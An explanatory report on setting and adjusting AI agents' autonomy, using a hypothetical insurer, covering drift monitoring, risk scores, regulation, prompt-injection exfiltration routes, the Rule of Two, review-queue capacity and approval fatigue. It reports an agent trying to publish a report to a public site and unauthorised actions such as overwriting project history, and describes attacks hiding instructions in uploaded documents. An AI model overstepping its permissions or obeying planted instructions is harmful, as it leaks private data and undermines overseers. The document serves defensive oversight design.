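Even without drift, estimates of rare errors are imprecise. The insurer's weekly audit of 100 claims includes about 20 from group C. After a year, the auditor would have checked about 1,040 group C claims and found about 10 errors, which is consistent with a true error rate from 0.5% to 1.8%. If an error costs $1,200, the cut-off is 0.7%, which falls inside that range, so a year of audits may not show whether group C needs review.

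An AI's decisions may also look normal for a while after its behaviour changes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could later exploit. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose converting the agent's written reasoning into numerical vectors and measuring how far the recent average has moved from the average for an approved set of cases. When the distance passes a threshold, a person reads a sample of the reasoning. If the distance passes 1.5 times the threshold, or the warning stays unresolved for too long, the agent stops work.

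This method could supplement audits but not replace them. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and they tested the method only in a simulation.

### When a fixed ceiling is better

Cost calculations are least useful for mistakes that are very rare and very expensive, because the result depends mostly on a guess about how likely the mistake is until the insurer has checked a very large number of cases. If a mistake would cost the insurer $500,000, reviewing every case where it could happen is worthwhile as long as its chance is above about 1 in 58,000. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 175,000 cases without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the chance is lower. That is its entire workload for 175 days, and someone would have to check every claim carefully.

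In such cases, a fixed autonomy ceiling, such as requiring a person's approval every time, works better. A ceiling also suits decisions that affect people's rights, where the main harm has no agreed monetary value. It is harder to weaken under pressure, because a manager who is short of reviewers can't get around it by lowering the estimated cost of an error.

Amazon Web Services recommends this kind of limit for AI agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can take low-risk, reversible actions alone, and medium-risk actions if it notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions always need a person's explicit approval.

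A ceiling that covers too many cases can weaken the review it is meant to guarantee. If the insurer treated every payment as irreversible, its reviewers would have to approve far more claims than they can check carefully. A narrower ceiling could require a person to confirm every refusal of an injury claim. With 50 injury claims a day, this would add at most 50 reviews a day, at a cost of up to $300. The reviewers could handle these along with the 250 reviews that the cost rule selects.

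### Two published risk scores

An organisation with dozens of agents may not know how often each one makes mistakes or how serious those mistakes are. It could instead score the agents by what they can do and how closely people supervise them. Two papers published in July 2026 propose ways to do this.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including whether people can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is, and how many people a failure could affect. The assessor also records the agent's autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

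An agent is high risk, or Tier 3, if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user is only an observer. Otherwise, it is medium risk if its highest score is 2 and low risk if it scores 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues designed the framework this way so that one serious risk still counts when the other scores are low. They also count an average of 1.5 or more as medium risk, but this never changes the tier, because any agent with that average has at least one score of 2 or 3.

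Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent, such as one that handles payments or claims, shows how much the result depends on the assessor. They give it 2 each for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity, and 1 for everything else. The total is 15, an average of 1.25, which makes it medium risk. But a score of 1 for authority to act means the agent is "read-only or advisory", and an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3 on their scale. Scoring such an agent correctly would make it high risk. They call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that assessors may interpret the scale differently.

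Narayanan and Nagaraj's materiality score, designed for financial institutions, uses a formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's potential impact, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of its tools' weights, up to a maximum of 20. The weights range from 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier here but the lowest-risk in ARC. Agents that score below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

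One of their examples is a system that makes credit decisions with no human review of individual actions. It has an impact score of 10, an autonomy score of 5 and a tool score of 9.5. Its total is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 9.5 = 33.8, which puts it in Tier 1.

If a person had to approve every action, the system's autonomy score would fall to 1 and, with the other inputs unchanged, its total would be 9.8. The system would drop to Tier 3, where Narayanan and Nagaraj require only checks on its outputs before it goes into use. That is reasonable if people check each decision carefully, but if they approve decisions without reading them, the system's effective autonomy is still close to 5. The formula also partly counts oversight twice, because the description of an impact score of 10 already includes the absence of human confirmation.

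The table compares how the review rule and the two scores respond to changes at the insurer.

| Change | Review rule | ARC | Materiality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs $1,200 instead of $400 | 450 reviews a day instead of 250 | No change | Rises only if someone raises the impact rating |
| The AI gets its first tool for irreversible payments | No change unless errors become more likely or costly | High risk | Rises by 2 points out of a possible 38, or more if the impact rating also rises |
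| Every group's error rate doubles | Same 250 reviews, but losses double | No change | No change |

Neither score includes how often the agent makes mistakes, so neither can show when drift in its error rate calls for a change in autonomy. The scores are more useful for setting an initial limit on autonomy and for deciding whether a new tool should change that limit. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment when an agent's abilities, tools or context change.

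Neither paper provides evidence that its score predicts harm. Liu and colleagues do not report testing whether different assessors reach the same result, or whether agents in the high-risk tier cause more incidents. Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 invented agents tests how a failure spreads between agents and whether their monitor detects drift, but not whether agents with higher scores cause larger losses. They also chose the weights and cut-offs themselves.

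### Legal requirements and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

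An organisation that gives a high-risk system more autonomy may therefore need to strengthen its oversight. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum error rate or the share of decisions people must check. There is also no settled way to test compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works.

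Article 14 does set a fixed limit for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for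 high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 probably won't cover the invented insurer's claims system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude motor and home insurance, and systems that manage health insurance claims, from the high-risk insurance category. The category does cover assessing risk or setting prices for individual customers' health or life insurance. If the insurer adapted its claims system to help set health premiums, the system could become high-risk even if the model stayed the same, so the insurer should get a legal check before changing how the system is used. The final guidelines may differ from the draft.

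Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a guidance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with case studies, including some on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Under the framework, organisations should assess factors including tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, autonomy and task complexity (Mayer Brown, 2026). They should keep this assessment up to date and regularly revise their account of possible threats. The framework also calls for human approval at defined checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions, and Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example. An insurer following the framework would have to decide whether a payment it can stop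 or recover for three days counts as irreversible, and reconsider if it switched to instant payments.

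## Data sensitivity: when new data should narrow what the AI may do

The hypothetical insurer receives 50 injury claims a day, which come with medical records. Suppose staff have kept those records away from the AI, and the head of claims now wants the AI to read them. Even if the AI makes no more mistakes than before, a mistake could now send a claimant's diagnosis to a stranger. The insurer can't undo that disclosure, whereas it can sometimes recover a wrong payment.

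A new class of data is one of five events that should make the insurer reconsider what the AI may do.

| Event | Example | What to check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class of data | The AI starts reading medical records | Types of data the AI can open | Let the AI only draft on those claims |
| Wider permissions | The AI can search all claim files, not just the current one | Files and tools within reach | Block the new access until someone reviews it |
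| Combined data sets | The insurer joins claims to another file | How many people share the same details | Remove a field or make it less exact |
| New destination | The AI writes to outside medical assessors | Recipients the AI can reach | Require approval for each message |
| Longer retention | The AI keeps notes from one claim to the next | How long copies last and who can read them | Shorten the period |

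Most of these triggers are yes-or-no conditions that the insurer can check without sampling any claims, but noticing the change is difficult. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI warns that a connector, which links an agent to another program, may be read-only today but gain the power to write or send after an update. OpenAI recommends blocking such new powers until the connector's owner has reviewed them, and keeping a list of the data, systems and actions within each agent's reach as a baseline for checking updates.

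Combined data sets are different because the risk is a matter of degree. Suppose the insurer removes the names from a year's 250,000 claims but keeps each claimant's postcode area and year of birth. With 2,000 areas and 60 birth years, there are 120,000 combinations. If claims were spread evenly, about 12% would have a combination that no other claim shared. Adding the month of the accident from a second file would raise that to about 84%, and anyone who knew those three facts about a neighbour could probably find the neighbour's claim. The insurer can count the claims in each combination before it joins the files, and refuse to join them if any group has fewer than, say, 10. That minimum is a judgement, and it may not protect claimants from an attacker who knows more than three facts.

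Good oversight can cause sensitive data to be kept longer. A full log of what the AI read would help an auditor, but it would also be a second copy of the medical records. OpenAI suggests logging each decision with a reference to the material it was based on, and keeping as little of the content as possible.

### Why sensitive data lowers the autonomy ceiling

Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous when the AI can also reach private data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three characteristics that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who hides instructions in the untrusted content may be able to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

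How freely the AI acts affects whether anyone can stop a leak of sensitive data. If it only drafts messages, a reviewer has a chance to notice that a letter to a garage contains a medical diagnosis. If it sends messages itself, the recipient may be the first person to see the leak.

Approval is only a partial defence, even when reviewers are careful. OpenAI points out that the agent has already read the sensitive records by the time someone approves its final message, and that approval does not stop the agent from disclosing them by another permitted route. The insurer therefore has to limit what the AI can read as well as what it can send.

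### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into an explicit trigger. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, such as by altering a record, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in the same session, the agent must not act autonomously. Meta requires supervision at a minimum, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The agent can act autonomously again if its developer removes one of them.

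The table applies the rule to four versions of the insurer's workflow. All four involve private data and outside documents, so the result depends on what the AI can do with them.

| Arrangement | Can it act or communicate freely? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts letters from ordinary claim files, and staff check and send them | No | Permitted |
| The AI drafts letters from medical records too, and staff check and send them | No | Permitted |
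| The AI pays approved windscreen repairers at fixed prices | Only within narrow limits | Probably permitted |
| The AI reads medical records and emails claimants, hospitals and assessors | Yes | Supervision required |

The rule catches the last arrangement, the dangerous one, but treats the first two alike because an ordinary claim file with a name and bank details already counts as private data. Adding medical records makes a leak much more harmful without changing the number of properties the rule counts. The insurer therefore needs a separate trigger for new classes of data.

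Medical records also rule out one of Meta's remedies, accepting only trusted inputs, because a medical report that a claimant uploads is both private and untrusted. The insurer could instead limit each session to one claim file, so that a claimant who hid instructions in their own report could extract only their own records. This would make a leak smaller but wouldn't prevent one, since a dishonest garage could still hide instructions in an invoice in the same file and extract the claimant's records.

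Supervision also takes reviewers' time. If the AI sends three messages for each injury claim, reviewers must approve 150 messages a day. They can carefully check 300 items a day, and the expected-loss rule already assigns them 250 claims. If checking a message takes as long as checking a claim, 100 messages a day would have to wait or go out without a careful check.

### How well the rule holds up

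Meta says the rule is needed only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. In late 2025, that was still a long way off. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers broke through most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. In October 2025, Willison also noted that the security team at Brave, a browser company, had found other companies' browser agents leaking private data through prompt injection.

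More recent results are better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code's auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automatic reviewer. But repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. If all ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 4%. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older Claude model. The 2025 test showed that attacks tailored to the defence in use succeed far more often, so these results don't yet justify dropping the rule for medical records.

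Willison supports the rule but objected to its first version, in which Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent combining untrusted input with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data property also covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that property could act only where nothing important was at stake. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the insurer's payment system is a sensitive system even if the AI never sees a medical record.

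Untrusted content can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. For example, a claimant could word a report so that the AI judges an injury to be worse than it is. The Rule of Two would permit an AI that only drafts the decision, but the draft would still be wrong, and a hurried reviewer might accept it.

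Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, or users who confirm a warning without reading it. It also reports no measurements of how many leaks the rule prevents. The support for the rule is therefore its reasoning, which is strong for data theft by prompt injection but weak for other kinds of leak.

### Judging an upload by its destination

An agent can leak data with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

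Claude Code's 2026 rules treat the same upload differently depending on where it goes. In auto mode, a classifier checks whether the destination repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. Sending a team's code to its own private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. The classifier is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

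The insurer could write similar rules for its own documents.

| Document | Insurer's claims system | Claimant's verified address | Approved medical assessor | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair estimate | Allow | Allow | Block | Require approval |
| Medical record | Allow | Require approval | Require approval | Block |

These rules require approval for only a few kinds of message and don't affect routine work. But an approved destination can still be the wrong one, as when one claimant's records go to another claimant's verified address. The software must check that the record and the recipient belong to the same claim. It must also recognise medical information that the AI has copied into an ordinary letter. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any action that would send marked data to an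 unauthorised destination.

### Asking for approval only when data looks sensitive

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an agent asks for approval only at sensitive moments. In the study, 450 people in the United States each had an AI agent speak for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The participants supplied real personal information, including facts they did not want the others in the chat to know.

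The experiment had three autonomy conditions. With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. With full autonomy, it sent every message itself and the participant could only watch. With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent most messages itself but asked for approval when a second AI model detected sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues also varied the agent's access to personal data, giving it all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. Combining these conditions made nine groups of 50 people each.

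Participants whose agent had full access to their data were more worried about privacy and trusted the agent less. Risk-contingent autonomy reduced both effects. Compared with having participants approve every message, it lowered privacy concern by 0.79 and raised trust by 0.49 on the study's scales. Full autonomy did not significantly change either. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that people felt more in control when the agent asked only at important moments, even though they actually had less control.

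The evidence that people also became better at catching leaks is weaker. In the risk-contingent condition, 68% of participants correctly identified whether the agent had leaked something, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With about 150 people in each condition, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance.

The detector missed 61 of the roughly 376 messages that contained sensitive information (16%), and in the risk-contingent condition each missed message went out without approval. The chats were also simulated and covered two everyday situations. Participants were protecting their own secrets, whereas a claims reviewer protects other people's and may take less care. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that users find selective approval more acceptable, but not that it is safe enough for medical records.

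### Responses in order of cost

When a data trigger fires, the insurer can start with the cheapest response and stop once the remaining risk is acceptable. The order of responses is approximate because their costs depend on the workflow.

1. **Redact the data.** To settle a claim, the AI may need the dates and cost of treatment but not the full medical history. Software can remove the rest, though it will miss some of it. If it missed as much as Zhang and colleagues' detector, about 8 of the 50 injury files a day would still contain something it should have removed.
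2. **Restrict the destination.** The insurer sets up a list of approved recipients once and then has to keep it current.
3. **Remove a tool.** Without email, the AI can save its messages for staff to send. This removes one route for a leak, but staff have to do the extra work.
4. **Require approval.** If each of the 150 messages a day costs as much to check as a claim, approval costs $900 a day.
5. **Move to a model under the insurer's control.** This keeps the records away from an outside vendor but requires equipment and expertise.
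6. **Exclude the AI.** Staff handle all 50 injury claims, or the most sensitive of them, by hand.

The first three reduce the AI's reach and can leave both settings unchanged. Requiring approval lowers autonomy, and excluding the AI lowers intensity.

Moving to another model keeps medical records in-house only if the insurer runs that model itself. OpenAI notes that an organisation can run an agent's software on its own machines while the agent still sends prompts and retrieved documents to an outside model provider. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a local model processes confidential material, while a cloud model, which the system treats as untrusted, runs the agent. But a local model that reads uploads and sends emails can still follow an instruction hidden in an upload, so the insurer would need the destination rules as well.

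The insurer should loosen one of these restrictions when it has removed the data, tool or destination that made the restriction necessary, or when tests with planted instructions show that another control works. Good performance is a weak reason to loosen one. Four weeks with few errors may show that the AI decides claims well, but the medical records are as sensitive as before.

### Legal duties to review a change

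The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess the impact on people before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for them. This includes processing health data on a large scale, though the regulation doesn't define "large". Where necessary, the organisation must also review whether its processing still follows that assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk" (Article 35(11)). UK law has the same wording.

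If the insurer is subject to the GDPR, letting the AI read medical records or email them would probably be a change in risk that requires a review under Article 35(11). The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require lowering the AI's autonomy. If a new assessment finds a high risk that the insurer can't reduce, the insurer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

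In the United States, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health plans, many healthcare providers and the contractors that handle health records for them. It generally doesn't apply to an insurer that covers only vehicles and homes, even if that insurer holds medical records. The rule's current text, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), requires organizations to evaluate their security periodically, including "in response to environmental or operational changes" that affect the security of electronic health records. Giving an AI agent access to those records would very likely count as such a change.

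The same rule allows access only to people and "software programs" that have been granted access rights. This fits the advice in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) to treat a healthcare agent as a new kind of user with its own access controls and logs. An organisation must also get written assurances from an outside vendor before letting it handle the records. The US health department proposed revising these standards in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), but the older wording was still in force on 4 June 2026.

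## Reviewer capacity: what to do when AI output exceeds what people can check

The insurer's cost rule selects 250 claims a day for review, and its six reviewers can carefully check 300, so their utilisation (the share of their capacity in use) is 83%. One absence would leave no spare capacity, because five reviewers can check only 250 claims. Requiring a person to confirm refusals of injury claims, as considered earlier, could add as many as 50 reviews a day and fill the capacity of all six.

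A team can't run at 100% utilisation for long without falling behind, because claims arrive unevenly, some take longer than others, and reviewers can't get back the time they lose when the queue is empty. The average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. The table assumes an eight-hour day in which the team as a whole finishes a claim every 1.6 minutes.

| Reviews needed a day | Utilisation | u/(1 − u) | Average wait |
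|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 2 | 3 minutes |
| 250 | 83% | 5 | 8 minutes |
| 270 | 90% | 9 | 14 minutes |
| 285 | 95% | 19 | 30 minutes |
| 297 | 99% | 99 | 2 hours 38 minutes |

Going from 250 reviews to 285 adds 14% to the work and almost quadruples the wait. These waits are still short for an insurance claim, but the team has less and less spare capacity to handle a busy day or cover for a sick colleague.

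### When missed errors come back as work

The wait also depends on how much tasks vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to AI-assisted work:

average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here c² is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of the average time. If every task takes equally long, c² is 0 and the middle factor is one half. The table above assumes that c² is 1. The formula also assumes that tasks arrive at random and treats the team as one very fast worker, which somewhat overstates the wait for six people. If tasks arrived in bursts, as claims do after a storm, the wait would be longer.

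AI can shorten the average task but make task times more variable. Most drafts need only a quick check, but a missed error may lead to a complaint that takes hours to resolve. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and 15% come back for further work that averages 2 hours 20 minutes. The average falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25.

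Suppose one task arrives every two hours on average. The formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes when people do the work by hand and 42 minutes when they use AI. The extra nine minutes of waiting cancel the nine minutes that AI saves on each task. If tasks arrive faster, at 0.9 an hour, the manual team is close to overload, and AI cuts the average wait from 5 hours to 3.1. The two methods give equal waits when the manual team would be busy 76% of the time. These figures come from a model that Bartolucci and Vivo did not test on a real workplace.

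In the same model, AI can help an overloaded team catch up only if review time plus the expected time spent on missed errors is less than the time the task takes by hand. In the example, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour falls further behind every day if it does them all by hand, and it must send at least 61% of them through the AI to keep up. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up even when AI drafts everything.

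At the insurer, 8.8 errors a day get past review or never reach it. If half of them return to the same six reviewers as complaints, and each complaint takes an hour, the complaints take as much time as about 27 reviews. Utilisation rises from 83% to about 92%, and the waiting factor from 5 to 12. A separate complaints team would keep the reviewers' utilisation at 83%, but would only move the work to other staff. To measure how much staff time the AI requires, the insurer has to follow each claim after the decision and count the later work too.

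### Letting the backlog decide what people review

The insurer's cost rule treats every review as costing $6. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add the cost of delay, because each case that joins the queue holds up the cases behind it. Their rule sends a case to a person when:

expected cost of letting the AI decide ≥ cost of a review + cost of making the queue one case longer

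The last term covers all the future delay that one more case would cause. In their model, delay does more harm as the queue grows, so adding a tenth case is worse than adding a second. A case must therefore be riskier to justify a review when the backlog is long.

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but the insurer's reviewers catch only 70% of errors. The insurer should therefore compare the loss that a review would prevent with the two costs on the right. Reviewing a group B claim, which has a 4% chance of error, prevents an average loss of $11.20. The review is worthwhile until the delay it causes costs more than $5.20. Beyond that point, only group A claims are worth reviewing, and reviews fall from 250 a day to 100 until the queue shortens.

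This rule gives the AI more freedom on busy days, when it decides cases that a person would have checked on a quiet day. Bartolucci and Vivo reach the same result with a different model. In one of their examples, making risky drafts more common increased congestion in the queue and raised the minimum risk at which a reviewer would check a draft from 11% to 33%. Reviewers following that rule would pass a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it.

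Fraudsters could exploit such a rule by flooding the queue with odd claims and then submitting the one they want paid. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some cases at random when errors may be deliberate. The insurer could set a minimum number of random checks to carry out however long the backlog gets.

### Backlog and drift together

Upward drift in the AI's error rate affects the rule in two opposing ways. Each case is more likely to be wrong, so the insurer should review more of them. But if the drift is likely to last, many risky cases will arrive in the coming days, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and is a reason to save it for the worst cases.

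Wang and Rachev need an added assumption to prove that the threshold falls during drift. At every risk level and queue length, drift must increase the loss from letting the AI decide by at least as much as it increases the loss from adding one more case to the queue. They consider this typical in fields such as healthcare and fraud, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

The assumption is stricter than it sounds. In the paper's simulation, drift adds nothing to the cost of a case with zero risk, so the condition holds only if drift never raises the cost of a place in the queue. The condition probably fails here, yet the threshold still fell. Lowering the threshold during drift may therefore be right in more cases than the proof covers, but an insurer with a long backlog can't assume it is.

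### When required reviews exceed capacity

No threshold can solve a shortage of reviewers. Wang and Rachev show that if keeping errors within a set limit takes more reviews, on average, than reviewers can do, either the queue grows without end or the organisation exceeds the error limit.

At the insurer, 450 claims a day are worth reviewing if a wrong decision costs $1,200. Suppose the head of claims requires all 450 to be reviewed. The six reviewers can check only 300 a day, so the backlog grows by 150 a day. After four working weeks it reaches 3,000 claims, and a new claim waits ten working days. With nine reviewers, utilisation would be exactly 100%. The insurer would need ten to bring it down to 90%, or eleven to bring it down to 82%.

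If the 450 reviews are worthwhile but not compulsory, the shortage matters much less. The reviewers can check all of groups A and B and 50 claims from group C, leaving 150 group C claims unchecked. Each of those 150 reviews would have prevented $8.40 in losses and cost $6, so the insurer gives up a net $360 a day. It should therefore decide which reviews are compulsory before a shortage arises. Otherwise, reviewers may spend their time on a low-value claim and let a dangerous one through.

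Because the limit applies to the average, a team can recover from a temporary overload. If the insurer needs 250 reviews on normal days and 450 during drift, it can keep up over time as long as drift affects less than a quarter of days. But ten days of drift would leave a backlog of 1,500 claims, which would take 30 days to clear because the team could review only 50 extra claims a day.

Wang and Rachev tested their rule in a simulation of content moderation. Ten items arrived each minute for five reviewers, and the penalty for the AI's errors doubled during drift. They compared three ways of setting the threshold.

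| Threshold | Total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Changes with the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Changes with the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full rule cut costs by 55% compared with the fixed threshold. Most of the saving came from responding to the queue. Responding to drift as well saved only another 3.5%, but it nearly halved severe errors. The fixed threshold was also a weak baseline. Its queue was almost empty, which suggests that it sent reviewers very little work, even though Wang and Rachev write that it built up massive queues. They also give the team's capacity as 7.5 items a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 items each can handle only 6. The results support watching the backlog, but they don't predict how much a real team would save.

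### What happened at a software company

Real teams can also keep a queue short by checking less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging adds it to the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

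The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and the review process changed a lot.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
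| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with a human review still more than doubled, while the number without one rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but we would expect this pattern if people were already doing as much careful review as they could.

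The company's usual measures of quality barely moved after the change. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because a lenient or automated reviewer may merge bad code as readily as good code. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are more informative, and they fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

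He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up. Reverts don't capture defects that nobody has found yet or code that works but is hard to maintain, and a rapid rise in new pull requests lowers reverts' share of the total. The company's label for AI-written changes may also have favoured safer ones. A team that dropped half its reviews could see the same flat figures for months before problems appeared.

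Human review doesn't always shrink as AI output grows. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. But in 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues note that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. An organisation that reports a review rate should therefore state who counts as a reviewer.

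### Approval fatigue

Checking more claims can catch fewer errors if reviewers have to rush. Suppose an error costs $1,200 and 450 claims are worth checking. If the insurer's reviewers carefully check only the 300 riskiest, which contain about 16.5 errors, they catch 70% of the errors, or about 11.6. All 450 claims contain 18 errors, but checking them all would raise each reviewer's load from 50 claims a day to 75. If rushing lowers the share they catch to below 64%, they will catch fewer errors despite doing 50% more reviews.

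*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the same effect for people who approve an AI agent's actions. In its model, reviewers tire as requests accumulate, so safety first rises and then falls as the agent asks about more of its actions. The paper calls for a study with real people to test this result. It also reports data from human reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which of 125 deliberately difficult actions were risky, so even a rested reviewer's judgement can't be treated as the correct answer.

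The strongest measurement of fatigue comes from the test described earlier, in which Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the test measured. Approving the command was harmless because Anthropic had changed only the text on the screen.

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

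| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both caught it | 137 |
| Only the classifier caught it | 800 |
| Only the tester caught it | 6 |
| Neither caught it | 110 |

Asking a person to approve every command, in addition to running the classifier, would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. That is a very small gain for the interruptions, at least with reviewers like these.

How far the result applies elsewhere is less certain. As noted earlier, Anthropic has a commercial interest and the setting was artificial. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. This is consistent with fatigue, but it isn't a measurement of one person's attention over time. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can look like reasonable work.

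The classifier did worse on the 52 real unauthorised actions in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17%. Some of those actions were in the test because an employee had caught and refused them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

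The classifier did better in other tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked it with artificial cases, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A buyer should therefore expect the miss rate to depend heavily on the kind of mistake, and should measure it on the buyer's own work.

The insurer's reviewers may catch a different share of errors than these testers did, since deciding a claim is a different task from approving a command. The insurer needs to measure that share because the case for review depends on it. If its reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, a review would pay for itself only on claims with more than an 11% chance of error, which would rule out even group A, at 10%.

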